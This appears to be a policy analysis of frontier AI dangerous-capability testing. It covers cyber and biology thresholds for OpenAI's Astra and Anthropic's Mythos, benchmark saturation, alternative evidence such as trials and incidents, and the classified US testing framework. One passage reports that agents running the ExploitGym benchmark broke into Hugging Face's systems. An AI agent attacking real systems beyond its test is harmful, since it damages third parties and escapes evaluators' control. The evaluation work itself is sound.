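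Astra reached the Critical level, but OpenAI still released it on September 3 with stronger safeguards, after delaying parts of its development and launch for several weeks. OpenAI now bases its case for safety on those safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to block the rest.

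OpenAI still uses a rule-out argument for its Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts to create new threats. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. Astra's best score was 0.40, and the threshold is 0.60. OpenAI reasons that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score suggests that the model can't do the harder task either.

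That is the right form of argument, but the thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI set three of the four with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them is difficult. Laboratory measurements are also noisy, which limits how well anyone could predict them. If the best achievable score on a test were below its threshold, no model could ever trigger a warning.

OpenAI no longer claims to rule anything out at the lower level, High. In biology, Astra is above the threshold on three of four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution and says that laboratory trials with people might change this. In AI research, OpenAI still places Astra below High. The model fixed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's own experiments, and the threshold is somewhere above that, so the margin on this test is at most nine bugs.

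In February 2026, Anthropic said that its cyber tests were saturated and that its other thresholds were getting harder to rule out. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, it gave the model only to a few major technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, as the policy group IAPS describes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Restricting access doesn't depend on a precise score and gives defenders time to repair flaws, but outsiders have less opportunity to check whether the restriction was necessary.

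Anthropic's formal cyber threshold may have been less useful here than OpenAI's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies AI companies had published by 2025. Anthropic's policy described the worrying abilities, such as finding chains of unknown flaws, but unlike OpenAI's, it didn't divide them into risk levels.

Google has kept a rule-out argument by adding harder tasks, the complete attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed. Epoch AI identifies these tasks as Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and says Irregular confirmed that different developers' scores are comparable. But by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had completed 36.7% of its runs on the benchmark, and by September GPT-6 Astra had completed 59%. Google's argument could still be sound for the Gemini models it tested, but a future model that scored as high as Mythos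 5 or Astra would need a new argument.

### Substitutes for exhausted benchmarks

Evaluators who can no longer rely on a benchmark have other kinds of evidence, most of them slower or more expensive.

| Evidence | Cost | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Scarce specialists | Days or weeks | Mixes the experts' skill with the model's |
| Tests on real software | High, including the work of repairing what the model finds | Days to months | More spending finds more flaws |
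| Controlled trials with people | $1.9 million for the biology trial described earlier | More than a year | Volunteers may not behave like attackers |
| Incidents | The damage done | Until someone detects the attack | Misses undetected attacks and failed attempts |
| Expert judgement | Low | Days or weeks | Depends on who the experts are and what they stand to gain |

In ordinary red-teaming, specialists direct the model towards promising targets and away from dead ends. The results are a fair measure of what a skilled attacker could do with the model, but a poor measure of what it could do alone. OpenAI avoided this problem by banning such steering. Experts also catch mistakes that automatic grading misses, such as the missing protections in the first browser. However, the experts in this test were OpenAI's own staff, and outsiders can't yet repeat it because OpenAI withholds the names of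 the targets until their makers have fixed them.

Counts of flaws in real software depend on how hard people search, even though they look more objective. Epoch AI found that recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, after Mythos Preview arrived. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have searched much more. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and code.

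The opposite problem arises when the software being tested has few flaws left to find. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. But other AI tools had already searched the same code, so even a much better model might have found almost nothing. A near-zero score on such an unusually hard task is weak evidence of what the model would find in neglected software.

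Controlled trials come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is whether people do better with the model than without it. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments with people the ideal way to set thresholds, though they also accept expert estimates. They note that volunteers may not have an attacker's motives or constraints. Trials also take time, and a finding of no effect can't rule out harm from stronger models that developers release in the meantime.

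Real incidents leave no doubt about whether the conditions were realistic. Jackson and colleagues describe an attacker with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025, and a state-sponsored campaign later that year in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, so they cover only what one company noticed and chose to publish. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a new model is safe, since few attackers may have had access to it yet.

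A capability test can itself cause a security incident. According to OpenAI, agents running the ExploitGym benchmark broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The break-in was stronger evidence than a benchmark score that models can attack real systems. It also made all later tests more expensive, because evaluators now need much stronger isolation for them.

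Every method involves expert judgement, since someone has to choose the threat model and the pass mark. Expert judgement is fast and cheap, but it can be badly wrong. In the biology trial, the share of people with access to models who finished the core tasks was about a fifth of the median forecast.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining these sources in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. For phishing, it might include the probabilities that a model writes a convincing message, that a filter stops it and that the recipient responds. A new benchmark score or incident report would update the relevant probability and everything that depends on it. Evaluators who disagree could more easily see which probability they dispute. But they would still have to supply the numbers, and for rare attacks many of them would be guesses.

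### How much the public cyber tests still show

David Slater of the security company Armadin has some evidence for his view that public cyber benchmarks are useless. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Slater says that Armadin's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and help from human experts. Slater also thinks the tests cover only the fundamentals and are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust benchmarks. But the results for the strongest models support Slater's main point, since ExploitBench can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model.

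The same benchmark is still useful for weaker models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, reports results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20. By the method used earlier, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws is at most 7%. A model that fails so consistently with known flaws is unlikely to be able to break many hardened systems through unknown ones.

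This rules out only one threat model. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a foothold. Because anyone can download the model, attackers can keep improving its scaffold or retrain it for years. A rule-out argument for an open model should therefore have a wider margin than one for a model the developer can withdraw.

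Other critics think laboratory scores exaggerate the danger. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that some security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, called Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview a marketing stunt. They have a reasonable case against the cyber ranges, since neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had active defenders. When AISI summarised its tests of Mythos Preview, it referred to systems with weak security.

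These critics are probably right about a well-defended network, but attackers can choose their targets. Suppose a model always succeeds in an undefended range, but real defenders would stop it 90% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried 30 similar companies would still have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. The range therefore overstates the danger to any one defended company, but only slightly overstates the chance of success for an attacker who would accept any victim. Such an attacker might worry more about being stopped about 27 times, since each failure could help the police or warn the next target.

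Laboratory tests can also understate the danger when the model has a small token budget or lacks human guidance. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the threat model, so a single score can't settle how dangerous a model is. Tests with active defenders would help most, because they would show how much a model's success rate falls when someone is trying to stop it.

### The classified tests in the United States

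The US government has chosen to do some of this testing in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave agencies until August 1 to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

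The White House says it met the deadline, but it has not disclosed what is in the AI framework or when companies will use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the voluntary framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

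Some details have come from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know the thresholds.

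*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA had a central role in the programme by late August, and that the agency's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies. In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

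Keeping this kind of test secret prevents developers from training on its tasks and lets an intelligence agency include attack methods that it could never publish. Goemans and colleagues listed the lack of such methods as a weakness of public safety cases and suggested working with governments to fix it.

Secret tests can saturate or produce false zeros like any others, and outsiders can't tell when this happens. If the NSA decides that a model isn't covered, the model may have failed easy tasks by a wide margin, or it may have run out of tokens on a very hard one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments.

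Without revealing the tasks, the government could also publish how many there are, how many tokens a model may use, and whether the best models score near the floor or the ceiling. Outsiders could then judge whether the tests can still support a rule-out argument.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on measurement grounds. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people can download it, so missing a capability matters most for these models. CAISI does test some of them. It published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's launch and only four days before July 27, the date by which the developer planned to make it downloadable.
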